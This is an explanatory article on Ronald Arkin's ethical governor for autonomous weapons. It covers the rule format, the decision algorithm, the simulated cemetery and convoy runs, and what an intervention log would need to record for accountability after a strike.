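# Intervention Logs of Ethical Governors in Autonomous Weapons and Robots

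## What is an ethical governor, and why would its log matter?

An ethical governor is a software component that checks what a robot is about to do against a list of explicit rules and blocks any action that breaks one. In the best-known example, a simulated drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and proposes to attack, but the governor blocks the attack because it would break a rule protecting cultural property. The governor then sends a message naming the rule to the drone's planning software, which passes it on to a human commander.

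Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built this governor with his students between 2006 and 2009. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the robot's behavioural controller, which turns sensor readings and mission orders into proposed actions, such as releasing a particular weapon. The governor sits between that controller and the actuators, the hardware that carries out actions. It can let a lethal proposal through or replace it with an acceptable alternative or no action. A suppression is an event in which the governor blocks a proposal.

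A human operator can also reverse the governor's decision. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, define an operator override as either allowing fire that the governor has forbidden or stopping fire that it has permitted.

An intervention log is the record of suppressions, permissions and operator overrides, with the reasons for each. The term is shorthand, because the Georgia Tech design sends parts of this record to different recipients. The system notifies the planning software and the operator of a suppression. If an override lets the robot fire against the rules, the system notifies military lawyers and, in theory at least, international authorities.

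### The law behind the rules

Arkin's group took its rules from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The laws of war, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law, are a body of treaties that includes the Geneva Conventions. The rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force in a given mission. The group's rules rest mainly on four legal ideas.

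Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, not civilians, protected buildings, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Engineers use "discrimination" for the corresponding judgment that a particular person or vehicle is a lawful target.

An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful under the rule of proportionality if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The law therefore tolerates some foreseen civilian deaths. Arkin and colleagues connect this to the medieval principle of double effect, which excuses harm to innocents if the attacker did not intend it and kept it in proportion. They adopt a stricter version from the philosopher Michael Walzer, the principle of double intention, which also requires the attacker to try to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible. The prototype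 applies this principle by searching for the combination of weapon and release position that destroys the target with the least collateral damage.

Military necessity, in its ordinary legal sense, limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. In the prototype, the term means only the level of importance that the designers or commanders assign to a target. The governor permits more civilian harm when that level is higher.

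Rules of engagement can be tighter than the law. For example, they may confine attacks to "kill zones" that commanders have marked on a map. In Arkin's design they can also oblige the robot to fire, which is less usual. Arkin and colleagues hold that a robot should fire only when its orders oblige it to, not merely when the law permits it. They concede that permission alone might conceivably be enough, but they require an obligation so that someone knowingly takes responsibility for what the robot will attack. Before the mission, the operator has to read and accept each obligation one by one.

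How well such rules translate into code is debatable, and Arkin's own writings differ on the question. The 2012 paper relies on fairly simple logic, on the ground that the laws of war and rules of engagement state relatively clearly what they require and forbid. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin listed familiar problems with ethical codes in general: abstract wording, conditions open to interpretation, and rules that conflict in particular cases. For example, the text of the cemetery rule protects buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, among other things, so somebody had to decide that cemeteries belong on that list and how close to one is too close.

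### Where the design came from

In 2006 Arkin proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He planned a survey in the first year, a design in the second and a working prototype in the third. Arkin called it "a hard sell" and said the grant was far smaller than his earlier defence grants. The project's final report, Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists three graduate students at half time, one undergraduate and a tenth of Arkin's time.

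The survey asked soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public what they thought of lethal robots. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, whether in open warfare or covert operations. Two thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, which is roughly what a suppression is. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a favourable view of technology, so the percentages do not represent public opinion well.

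The project's other objective was to build what the final report calls an artificial "conscience", a set of limits on the robot's actions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. One of its stated purposes was to ensure "that accountability is engineered into these systems from the onset", so some form of record was part of the idea from early on.

The project's larger aim was a robot that breaks the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, though Arkin does not claim that such robots would be perfect. The publisher's page for *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, his book that came out of the project, quotes the hypothesis he gave *The New York Times* in 2008: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can".

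Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, because it has no need to protect itself. It also has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment, he says, and it need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. He cites the view that scenario fulfilment contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors eventually, and to combine information from more sources than a soldier could in the time available.

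The other half of Arkin's case is about soldiers, and draws on a 2006 study by the US Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and Marines deployed in the Iraq war. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. A machine that records its own conduct does not depend on a comrade's willingness to come forward. Arkin also suggests that robots in mixed teams of soldiers and robots could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and that their presence alone might reduce violations.

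These figures are good evidence that soldiers fall short of the law, but they provide no evidence that robots would do better. Arkin acknowledges this by calling his own steps "very preliminary". The "daunting problems" he lists include achieving perception good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants.

The final report recommends several mechanisms for an ethical robot. One builds the limits into each behaviour from the outset. Another uses a variable that stands in for guilt to restrict the robot's weapons after it has done unexpected harm. A third shows operators what they are responsible for. The governor is the least invasive, since it leaves the rest of the robot unchanged and suppresses bad actions after the controller proposes them. Arkin and colleagues describe it as largely a "bolt-on component".

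Arkin's group took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine. In Watt's device, weights on a spinning shaft swing outward as the engine speeds up, and their movement closes the steam valve. The governor thus keeps the engine's power within bounds. Arkin's group saw the behavioural controller as the engine and the law as the bounds.

The arrangement is useful for existing robots because their controllers don't have to be redesigned. However, it relies heavily on the governor. In the group's test scenarios, the controller's default was to attack every enemy target it had identified, so all of the restraint had to come from the governor.

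### Has anyone used it?

The prototype ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning robot missions. MissionLab can run real robots as well as simulated ones, according to the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's project page, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, but the governor's test scenarios used simulated aircraft. Arkin and colleagues called the work "proof of concept only" and warned that its rules might not capture what a battlefield requires.

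There appears to be no public report of an armed force using this governor, or a closely related one, in a weapon in service. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because armed forces keep much of their weapons software secret, but Arkin's remarks also suggest that the governor has not been deployed. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback", and that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use it. In the 2017 UNODA chapter he still described the military governor as a prototype and judged that battlefield use of ethical software of this general kind was "likely a decade or two away". By then the idea had spread to other fields, including work on a small robot meant to ease relations between Parkinson's patients and their carers.

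Later American military funding has gone to measurement. The *ASIMOV* programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a proposed use of an autonomous system is and how ready the system is for it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. The New Republic reports a budget request of $5 million for 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025, and names the weapons makers RTX and Lockheed Martin among the winners. These sums are far larger than Arkin's grant, but they pay for benchmarks, which do not stop a weapon from firing.

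Weapons that pick their own targets have reached the battlefield. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, probably the first such deaths. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report on a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian investigators and outside experts, people had programmed the drone to fly to the area, and its onboard software reportedly chose what to hit. Nothing public so far suggests that either weapon carried a governor.

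### What a log might settle

The case for keeping a log begins with the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that using fully autonomous robots in war is unethical. He argued that someone must be responsible for a war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame the commander who deployed a machine for the machine's choice. Arkin and colleagues reply that responsibility can be made explicit at each stage, for the people who write a rule and translate it into code, the operator who accepts the mission, and anyone who later overrides the governor. After an unlawful strike, investigators could use the log to determine whether the relevant rule was missing, a programmer had encoded it badly, or two officers had overridden it.

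This works only if people can read the rules. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls many AI weapons black boxes. Arkin's group wanted people to be able to inspect and correct what the robot treated as true and as forbidden, so it advised against opaque machine learning in any of the ethical components.

Even a readable log leaves doubt about whether the rules govern the action. In the cemetery case, the message correctly names the cultural-property rule as the one the attack would have broken, but the drone might not have fired even without that rule. The fighters were a low-priority target, and the governor had not yet run its check on civilian harm, which might have stopped the attack anyway. To find out, someone would have to switch the rule off and rerun the same case, which engineers call ablation.

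A second doubt is whether the log records the judgments that matter most. The machine-readable cemetery rule has two conditions, that the target is discriminated and that it is close to a cultural landmark. Both are evidence assertions, true-or-false statements built from sensor data and mission information, and the rule does not test whether they are correct. The comparison with Watt is least helpful here, because a steam governor responds to the speed of a shaft that physically turns it, while an ethical governor depends on a prior judgment about who the people on the ground are. Arkin and colleagues state that their research assumes accurate discrimination, and that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

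Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who applied for ASIMOV money, made a related complaint to The New Republic. He found it baffling that no one was paying attention to the input data used as evidence or intelligence. If the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone misclassified a petrol station as a military object, a governor placed after it would have treated that classification as fact, and the governor's log might well have shown every rule satisfied.

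## How does the governor decide, and what does each step leave behind?

In the 2009 prototype, six software modules stand between a proposed attack and the weapons. An evidence generator turns data about the target and its surroundings into evidence assertions and stores them in a shared memory called the evidence blackboard. A constraint marshaller fetches the rules, and a constraint interpreter tests them against the assertions. If the attack passes, a collateral damage estimator searches for an acceptable weapon and a position to release it from. A lethality permitter then sends the attack to the actuators or blocks it.

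Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, distinguish between getting an explanation from a robot after a decision and reconstructing how it reached the decision after something has gone wrong. They count the governor among the systems that can justify their reasoning explicitly, and its suppression message to the planning software gives an investigator an explanation. A reconstruction, however, needs the data produced along the way, and none of the governor's six modules is responsible for keeping those data.

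### Turning data into evidence

The process starts when the behavioural controller proposes a lethal action. The evidence generator receives the proposal along with sensor data, information about the target, and mission details such as the boundaries of the kill zones. It can also use outside intelligence, which in the original design comes from the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network. The design specifies a certainty score for each target and a threshold the score must reach.

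In the cemetery case, the generator produced at least four assertions about the target: it was inside a kill zone, it was discriminated, it was close to a cultural landmark, and it was a muster (a gathering of troops). Dennis and Fisher point out that the test scenarios supplied the target information up front, so the generator did not have to work from a blurred image or a disputed report.

The interpreter receives only the assertions, each of which reduces a lot of information to a single true or false. The assertion about the landmark doesn't include its name, its distance or the map used to locate it. If the map had misplaced the cemetery by a kilometre, the assertion would have looked the same. A useful log would therefore also need to record the inputs, or at least the coordinates, the certainty score and the source of each item.

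The blackboard's contents are also short-lived. According to Arkin and colleagues, the governor recomputes them and tests the rules again in every cycle in which the controller proposes an action. If the drone had kept circling the funeral and proposing to attack, the assertion about the landmark would have become false once the fighters had walked far enough from the graves, and that prohibition would no longer have applied. To show why the verdict changed, a log would need a time-stamped copy of the blackboard for each cycle.

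### How the governor stores a rule

Each constraint is a small record with a fixed set of fields. The cultural-property rule that stopped the cemetery attack looks like this:

| Field | Entry for the cultural-property rule |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
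| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The general format also has a classification field, which the governor uses only to put constraints in order. The classes in the original design include military necessity, proportionality, discrimination and double intention.

The verdict depends on the type, the activity field and the logical form. The origin and the two descriptions don't affect it, but they let the operator or the planning software find out why the governor permitted or suppressed an attack. Because the text a person reads and the formula the interpreter runs are separate entries, somebody has to keep them consistent. If a programmer typed the wrong formula, the operator would still receive a correct statement of the law. Quoting only the description in the log would hide the error, so the log should also contain the formula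 as it stood at the time.

The prototype stores its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply to every mission and seldom change. The design requires "two-key permission" to change them, so that no one person can do it alone. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Either database can contain prohibitions, but only short-term memory contains obligations, because they come only from the rules of engagement.

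The constraint marshaller searches both databases for active constraints and passes them to the interpreter. An inactive constraint has no effect on the mission, so it cannot appear in a suppression message, and a log made up only of these messages omits it. If someone had switched off the cultural-property rule before the funeral, the record of the attack would not mention the rule. An investigator could find the omission by comparing the marshaller's complete list of active constraints with what the databases should contain, but only if someone had saved the list.

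### The order of the tests

The algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military necessity, and someone has assumed responsibility. In his 2009 book, Arkin sets out a similar protocol in which the robot confirms that specific people have accepted responsibility, checks necessity, distinguishes combatants from noncombatants as well as it can, and uses the minimum force required.

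The governor then works through four questions:

1. Is the target sufficiently discriminated?
2. Are all the active prohibitions false?
3. Is at least one active obligation true?
4. Is there a weapon and release position that would keep the expected harm proportionate?

It permits the attack only if every answer is yes. Let D stand for adequate discrimination, F₁ to Fₙ for the active prohibitions, O₁ to Oₘ for the active obligations, and P for a successful search for a proportionate attack. The rule is then:

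**Fire = D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P**

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A single true prohibition blocks the attack, however many obligations are true. The third test needs only one true obligation, but if none is true, the governor suppresses the attack even if no prohibition is true.

Because of this asymmetry, the effect of missing rules depends on which rules are missing. If the obligations, which are held in short-term memory, fail to load, none can be true and the robot cannot fire. If the prohibitions, which are held in long-term memory, fail to load, none of them can be true either, so every action passes the second test. The robot could then go on carrying out its orders without applying the laws of war, and its log would correctly show that the attack had broken no active prohibition.

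The word "satisfied" could also mislead someone reading such a log. Arkin and colleagues call the set of prohibitions "satisfied" when every prohibition is false, and the set of obligations "satisfied" when any obligation is true. An entry that read "constraint satisfied" would be ambiguous unless it also identified the constraint as a prohibition or an obligation.

In the cemetery case, the interpreter found both parts of the cultural-property formula true, so the attack failed the second test. The interpreter then sent a suppression message to the lethality permitter, which removes the lethal part of the robot's behaviour. In the prototype, this means the robot resumes its mission. The governor stopped before checking the obligations, so this run produced no evidence on whether the drone had orders to attack musters.

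The log could also have left out other broken prohibitions, because the published algorithm does not specify whether the interpreter stops at the first one it finds or tests every prohibition. If it stops, the order of the classes in the classification field decides which broken prohibition the governor reports.

The cultural-property formula requires the target to be discriminated, so it is false for a group of people whom the drone has not identified. If such a group stood in the same cemetery, only the first test would protect them, and the log would contain no reference to the cemetery. The test scenarios did little to exercise that first test, because the controller proposed attacks only on targets it had already discriminated.

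One advantage of this part of the design is that people can check it. The interpreter is a simple program written in Lisp, and the formulas combine true-or-false statements. Given the blackboard's contents and the list of active constraints, an investigator could work out the answers to the second and third questions with pencil and paper. They could not check the assertions themselves or the search that comes next this way.

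### The search for a weapon and a release position

In a second test scenario, the process ran to the end. The drone, carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, found an enemy convoy in a kill zone. A hospital was to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The interpreter found no true prohibitions and one true obligation: "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

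No prohibition applied even though the hospital was close to the convoy, probably because the hospital rule forbids only attacks on hospitals themselves, whereas the cultural-property rule forbids attacks on anything near a landmark. If so, the governor would forbid attacking a convoy beside a cemetery with any weapon on board, but would allow an attack on a convoy beside a hospital as long as the blast did not reach the building. The laws of war do not obviously require stricter protection for the cemetery. The difference seems to result from how the programmers wrote the two rules, and an investigator would notice it only by comparing the formulas.

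The collateral damage estimator then searched for a way to attack, using a table of weapon characteristics whose figures Arkin's group made up for the demonstration. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, the chain gun has a 2% chance of success, the Hellfire 20% and the GBU-12 90%. Noncombatants may be hurt within 1 foot for the chain gun, 20 feet for the Hellfire and 2,000 feet for the GBU-12, which can also damage buildings within 500 feet.

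The search starts with the most effective weapon and goes through each release position that would destroy the target. It checks each position against the prohibitions again, this time accounting for the blast. If the position breaks none, it estimates the "carnage", a single figure based on structural damage and casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the importance of the target, or if every position breaks a prohibition, the search repeats with a less effective weapon. When it runs out of weapons, it returns "Failure".

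What counts as too high depends on the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's group describes these values as purely hypothetical. Necessity levels 3 and 4 have the same effect, and level 5 sets no limit, so only the prohibitions still restrain the attack. The table does not give the number of deaths at which "low" becomes "medium". Raising the necessity level from 2 to 3 can turn a suppression into a permission even if the rules and the situation on the ground stay the same. For this part of the decision, the most important information in a log might be the necessity level and the name of the person who set it.

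The convoy case shows how much these labels can affect the governor's decision. The group set the necessity of targets in this mission at 2 and called that relatively low, but it called the necessity moderate when describing the attack on the convoy. The governor ruled out release positions from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital, because damaging a hospital is prohibited. It also ruled out positions from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the target was not important enough to justify that much harm. It then found a position from which the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack.

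Arkin's group presents this result as minimising casualties, but the published algorithm minimises them only for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that passes. Once the GBU-12 passed, the algorithm would not have gone on to try a Hellfire, which has a much smaller blast and might have spared the taxi. A Hellfire was also far less likely to destroy the convoy, so the bomb may have been the better military choice. Under Walzer's principle, though, an attacker should accept some disadvantage to protect civilians, and the algorithm did not weigh the lower chance of destroying the convoy against the lower risk to the taxi. A log should therefore list the weapons that were never tried as well as the one chosen.

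This stage could leave the fullest record, because for every weapon and position it examines, the estimator has a list of broken prohibitions or, if there are none, an estimate of the damage. The lethality permitter receives only the result that the attack is permissible with the selected weapon and from the selected position. This weapon and position may differ from those the controller proposed, so the log of a permitted attack would also need to include the original proposal.

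The estimate of collateral damage does have a use after the strike. Arkin and colleagues describe a separate component, the ethical adaptor, which maintains the variable for guilt. It compares the damage the robot observes with the damage the governor predicted. For each type of damage i, guilt increases if:

**dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ**

In this formula, dᵢ is the observed damage, d̂ᵢ is the estimate and tᵢ is a threshold. If the threshold for noncombatant casualties is zero, one unexpected death increases guilt. In one simulated mission, a robot helicopter bombed an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians would die, and ground forces then found that it had killed two. The system has to keep the estimate at least until it can compare it with the observed damage, so a log could preserve it with little extra work. An investigator could then tell a strike that was estimated to kill no civilians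 from one that the governor permitted despite an estimate that civilians would die.

### Seven routes to holding fire

The process can end without an attack in seven ways. For each one, the last column of the table shows what the algorithm produces and, where that is not enough, what a log would have to add.

| Where the process stops | Reason | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first test | No authority to use lethal force, no military necessity, or nobody has assumed responsibility | Nothing, because the algorithm does not run; a log would have to add the missing precondition |
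| Discrimination | The identification of the target is too uncertain | A general status report; a log would have to add the score and the threshold |
| Prohibitions | The target has surrendered or is wounded | A change to noncombatant status and a request for friendly forces to take a prisoner |
| Prohibitions | Some other prohibition is true | A report that identifies the constraint, and a request to replan |
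| Obligations | No obligation is true | No single rule to blame; a log could list the obligations tested |
| Search for a weapon | Every position that would destroy the target breaks a prohibition | "Failure"; a log would have to add the prohibition for each position |
| Search for a weapon | There are lawful positions, but the harm is too great for the target's importance | "Failure"; a log would have to add the estimate and the necessity level |

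The cemetery attack took the fourth of these routes, which has the clearest explanation. The decision can be traced to a named rule, and the algorithm calls for the robot to "report and replan". The other routes provide less explanation. If the drone declines to attack a lorry because nobody has ordered attacks on lorries, every obligation is false, so no particular one is the reason, and the algorithm just has the robot continue its mission. Each pass ends with the instruction "Report status", but the algorithm does not define what the status report contains.

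The two failures of the weapon search are the easiest to confuse, because the search returns the same word for both. If every possible attack would damage a hospital, the drone has no lawful way to strike the target with the weapons it carries. But if the only obstacle is that too many civilians would die for a target of level 2, the commander could remove it by raising the target to level 3. An investigator would want to know which had happened, especially if someone raised the level and the drone then attacked.

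The 2009 version of the algorithm had no branch for a failed search. It went straight from the search to the attack, although according to the accompanying explanation, a failed search should lead to suppression. The version that Arkin and colleagues published in 2012 adds this branch, in which the robot continues its mission without engaging. The algorithm still has no step for reporting why the search failed.

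As guilt builds up, the ethical adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum level, it disables them all until people have reviewed the robot's actions. A later search might fail because the only suitable weapon had been disabled. The governor's record would show that the attack was impossible with the remaining weapons, but the reason the weapon was disabled would be an earlier strike.

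A more recent proposal would collect some of the intermediate data needed to separate these cases. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, uses the convoy, hospital and taxi scenario again as a test case for a DARPA-funded method of scoring autonomous weapons. They plan to simulate many variants of a mission and collect raw observations through "test ports" at three points: when the weapon senses its target, when it reasons about the context and when it reasons about the attack. These observations would be evidence for a score, in which 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 that it meets the legal minimum. The ports are part of the simulation, and the paper does not propose a similar recorder for weapons in service.

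## What records of suppressions exist, and what do they contain?

All public records of an ethical governor blocking a weapon seem to come from simulations. Arkin's group ran these in MissionLab and published written descriptions, screenshots and videos of them. No logs from military operations or datasets of suppressions by later weapon governors are publicly known.

### What is publicly available

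The final report that Arkin sent to the US Army Research Office in September 2009 lists four videos. They show the governor, the operator's interface to it, the ethical adaptor, and the responsibility advisor, a program that tells operators what they are accepting responsibility for. The report lists no log files, scenario files or source code. Someone watching a video can see that the drone held its fire, but can't look up the contents of the evidence blackboard or the list of active rules.

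MissionLab is free for research and teaching, as Arkin and colleagues note, so outsiders could build similar scenes. Repeating the original runs would be harder because Arkin's group printed only three of the prohibitions it used. One confines attacks to the mission area, and the other two protect cultural property and hospitals. The group says the simulation used many more.

Some of the published tests could not have produced a suppression. Arkin and colleagues tested the responsibility advisor, which works before a mission starts, on a case based on real video footage in which an Apache helicopter fired on three insurgents who were planting a bomb. It killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then instructed to kill the wounded man. An experimenter pretended to be a new user, and the advisor correctly displayed the duties towards prisoners that would apply to a drone on a similar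 mission.

The closest thing to a later public record is the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, a repository with simulation playbacks of several missions and a 90-megabyte archive of the project's website. The project grew out of dissatisfaction with earlier approaches, which Brutzman, Davis and colleagues criticized in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* as either highly abstract or built into one robot's software in a way that nobody could repeat.

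Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School do much of the checking before the mission. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report they prepared for the weapons maker Raytheon, describes how they write mission orders in a form that both people and machines can read, test the orders for logical coherence and then run them in simulation. If a bad order fails the coherence test, the robot never proposes the action, so a governor has nothing to suppress. A project summary from the school with the same title gives examples such as a drone searching for a sailor overboard or escorting refugees in a lifeboat, and describes field experiments as future work.

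### The event behind the cemetery scenario

In July 2006, US forces in southern Afghanistan watched a large group of Taliban insurgents standing in rows on open ground. The military later said there were more than 100, while NBC News counted 190, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. US forces considered bombing the group but decided not to after concluding that the insurgents were in a cemetery, probably at a funeral for fighters killed nearby earlier that day.

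Arkin and colleagues modelled the cemetery scenario on an Associated Press story about this decision and treated the event as "ground truth". That is reasonable for the outcome, since the governor and the US forces both held fire, but less so for the reason, which the military's statement did not give. NBC, quoting an unnamed officer, attributed the decision to the rules of engagement, whereas the governor's rule lists the laws of war as its origin. Defence officials also told reporters that they could not promise always to avoid such sites, because militants often take cover in them, but the governor's prohibition makes no exception for such cases.

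The match between the simulation and the real event is therefore weak evidence that officers apply the rule in the governor's message. The simulated record is still better than the real one in that it gives a reason. However, the simulated drone left no sensor image, while the public has a photograph of the real gathering.

### Reconstructing the two log entries

Arkin's group set the cemetery and convoy scenarios on the same map. The drone flew a fixed path through two kill zones, with authority to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The cemetery was in one zone, and the hospital and apartment building were in the other. The targets had a military necessity of only 2 because the group knew of no high-priority targets in the area.

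The governor suppressed the attack at the cemetery and permitted the one on the convoy, despite the risk to the people in the taxi. The entries below reconstruct what an intervention log would have contained from the published descriptions. "Not published" marks information missing from those descriptions.

| Field | Cemetery run | Convoy run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Not published | Not published |
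| Proposed action | Attack a gathering of soldiers; weapon not published | Attack a convoy; weapon not published |
| Surroundings | Kill zone, close to a cemetery; distance not published | Kill zone, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south; distances not published |
| Sensor data | Not published | Not published |
| Certainty score and threshold | Not published | Not published |
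| Evidence assertions | In a kill zone; discriminated; close to a cultural landmark; a muster; any others not published | Not published as a list |
| True prohibitions | Cultural Proximity Prohibition; any others not published | None |
| True obligations | Not tested | "Enemy convoys must be engaged" |
| Military necessity | 2 | 2, but "moderate" in the account of the attack |
| Rejected alternatives | None, because the weapon search did not run | Bomb positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building; number, coordinates and damage estimates not published |
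| Expected civilian harm | Not estimated | Possible deaths in the taxi; number not published |
| Verdict | Suppression | Permission to drop a GBU-12 from the selected position |
| Recipient of the reason | Planning software, for the human commander | Not published |
| Operator override | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The missing certainty scores matter less here than they would in the field, because the programmers had put the soldiers on the map themselves and there was no real doubt about who they were. After a real strike, the score and its threshold would be among the first things an investigator asked for.

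The cemetery entry does not show whether the drone had orders to attack, because the governor stopped before testing the obligations. However, the responsibility advisor's version of the scenario shows the operator both an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. The drone in the governor's run therefore probably had an order to attack gatherings of soldiers. A log of that run would record the prohibition that stopped the attack but not the order that conflicted with it. If commanders kept sending out drones with orders that conflicted with the law, the suppressions alone would not make that obvious.

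### Who was inside the blast radius?

The missing distances in the convoy entry are more serious. The group's weapon table gives the GBU-12 a 1,000-foot radius for casualties among combatants, half its 2,000-foot radius for noncombatants. Suppose that the bomb also has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it. If the hospital was less than 1,000 feet from the convoy, it was less than 2,000 feet from every point where the bomb could usefully land:

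**distance from bomb to hospital ≤ distance from bomb to convoy + distance from convoy to hospital < 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 feet**

In that case the patients would have been inside the radius for noncombatant casualties wherever the bomb fell, even though the building could have escaped damage. The same is true of the residents of the apartment building.

Arkin's group describes the hospital as a short distance from the convoy but mentions only the people in the taxi as possible deaths. The hospital may have been more than 1,000 feet away, or the estimator may have assumed that people inside an undamaged building were safe, which would be a significant assumption about a 500-pound bomb. An investigator with the distances and the casualty estimate for each position could find out which. The published account says that neither building was damaged, which a reader could easily take to mean that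 nobody inside was at risk.

The taxi had less protection than either building. None of the three printed prohibitions applies to a civilian car, so its occupants counted only in the damage estimate. That estimate was low enough for a level 2 target. A log that listed only the rules tested would not show that the taxi was there.

### The run with the most numbers

The ethical adaptor, which disables weapons after unexpected harm, has a published run with a complete calculation. In the mission where the robot helicopter's bomb killed two civilians whom the governor had not expected to die, the blast also badly damaged a civilian building. Arkin and colleagues compute the resulting guilt as:

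**0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75**

The terms in the brackets stand for friendly casualties, civilian deaths, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and structural damage beyond what it allowed. In each term, the first number is the amount of harm and the second is its weight. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance.

This was enough to disable the helicopter's bombs. At the next target it had to use a Hellfire missile, which again caused more civilian casualties than the governor had estimated. Guilt then reached its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon.

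A figure like 57.75 is less precise than it looks, because the designers acknowledge that they chose the weights arbitrarily. The total also depends on the mission's importance. The same deaths and damage would have produced 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. The zero for friendly casualties depends on a convention of treating zero times infinity as zero. That product has no defined value, and many programming languages would return an error code instead of a number. No one could interpret the total unless the log also included the weights and the mission's importance.

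### How much the runs prove

In 2009 it was not obvious that anyone could build a working governor, but the simulations show that its parts can work together, from building assertions to reporting the rule that stopped an attack.

The runs are very weak evidence of how reliably a governor would prevent unlawful attacks. Arkin's group chose the scenes, wrote the rules and drew the map, so it knew the right answer for the cemetery before the run started. It also published no rerun of the cemetery case without the cultural-property rule.

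The sample is also only one attack. Even if the cemetery attack had been drawn at random from all the unlawful attacks a drone might propose, one correct suppression would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a governor that misses up to 95% of them.

The convoy result also depends on the invented weapon figures. If the group had given the GBU-12 a structural damage radius of 1,500 feet instead of 500, there might have been no release position that would destroy the convoy and spare the hospital. The governor would then have moved on to the Hellfire, and the taxi might have been safe. The governor was correct to permit the bomb given the numbers the group entered, but this is little evidence of what a governor would do with real weapons.

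A proper test would need many scenes, including lawful attacks, and people other than the programmers to decide in advance which attacks were lawful. It could then measure how often the governor permits an unlawful attack and how often it suppresses a lawful one. Neither published run includes either error rate.

### Why the number of suppressions says little

Suppose an armed force did publish a log, and that it contained 50 suppressions. It would be tempting to read this as 50 unlawful attacks prevented, or as a sign that the robot was dangerous. Neither reading is safe, because the number depends on several things at once. If the controller proposes N attacks, the expected number of suppressions is:

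**N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]**

Here p is the share of proposals that are unlawful, s is the share of unlawful proposals that the governor suppresses, and f is the share of lawful proposals that it suppresses by mistake. Very different robots can produce the same total. The figures in this example are hypothetical:

| Robot | Proposed attacks | Unlawful proposals | Unlawful proposals suppressed | Lawful proposals suppressed | Total suppressions | Unlawful attacks permitted |
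|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Robot A's governor works perfectly. Robot B carries out 450 unlawful attacks. Robot C never proposes an unlawful attack, and its governor only hinders it.

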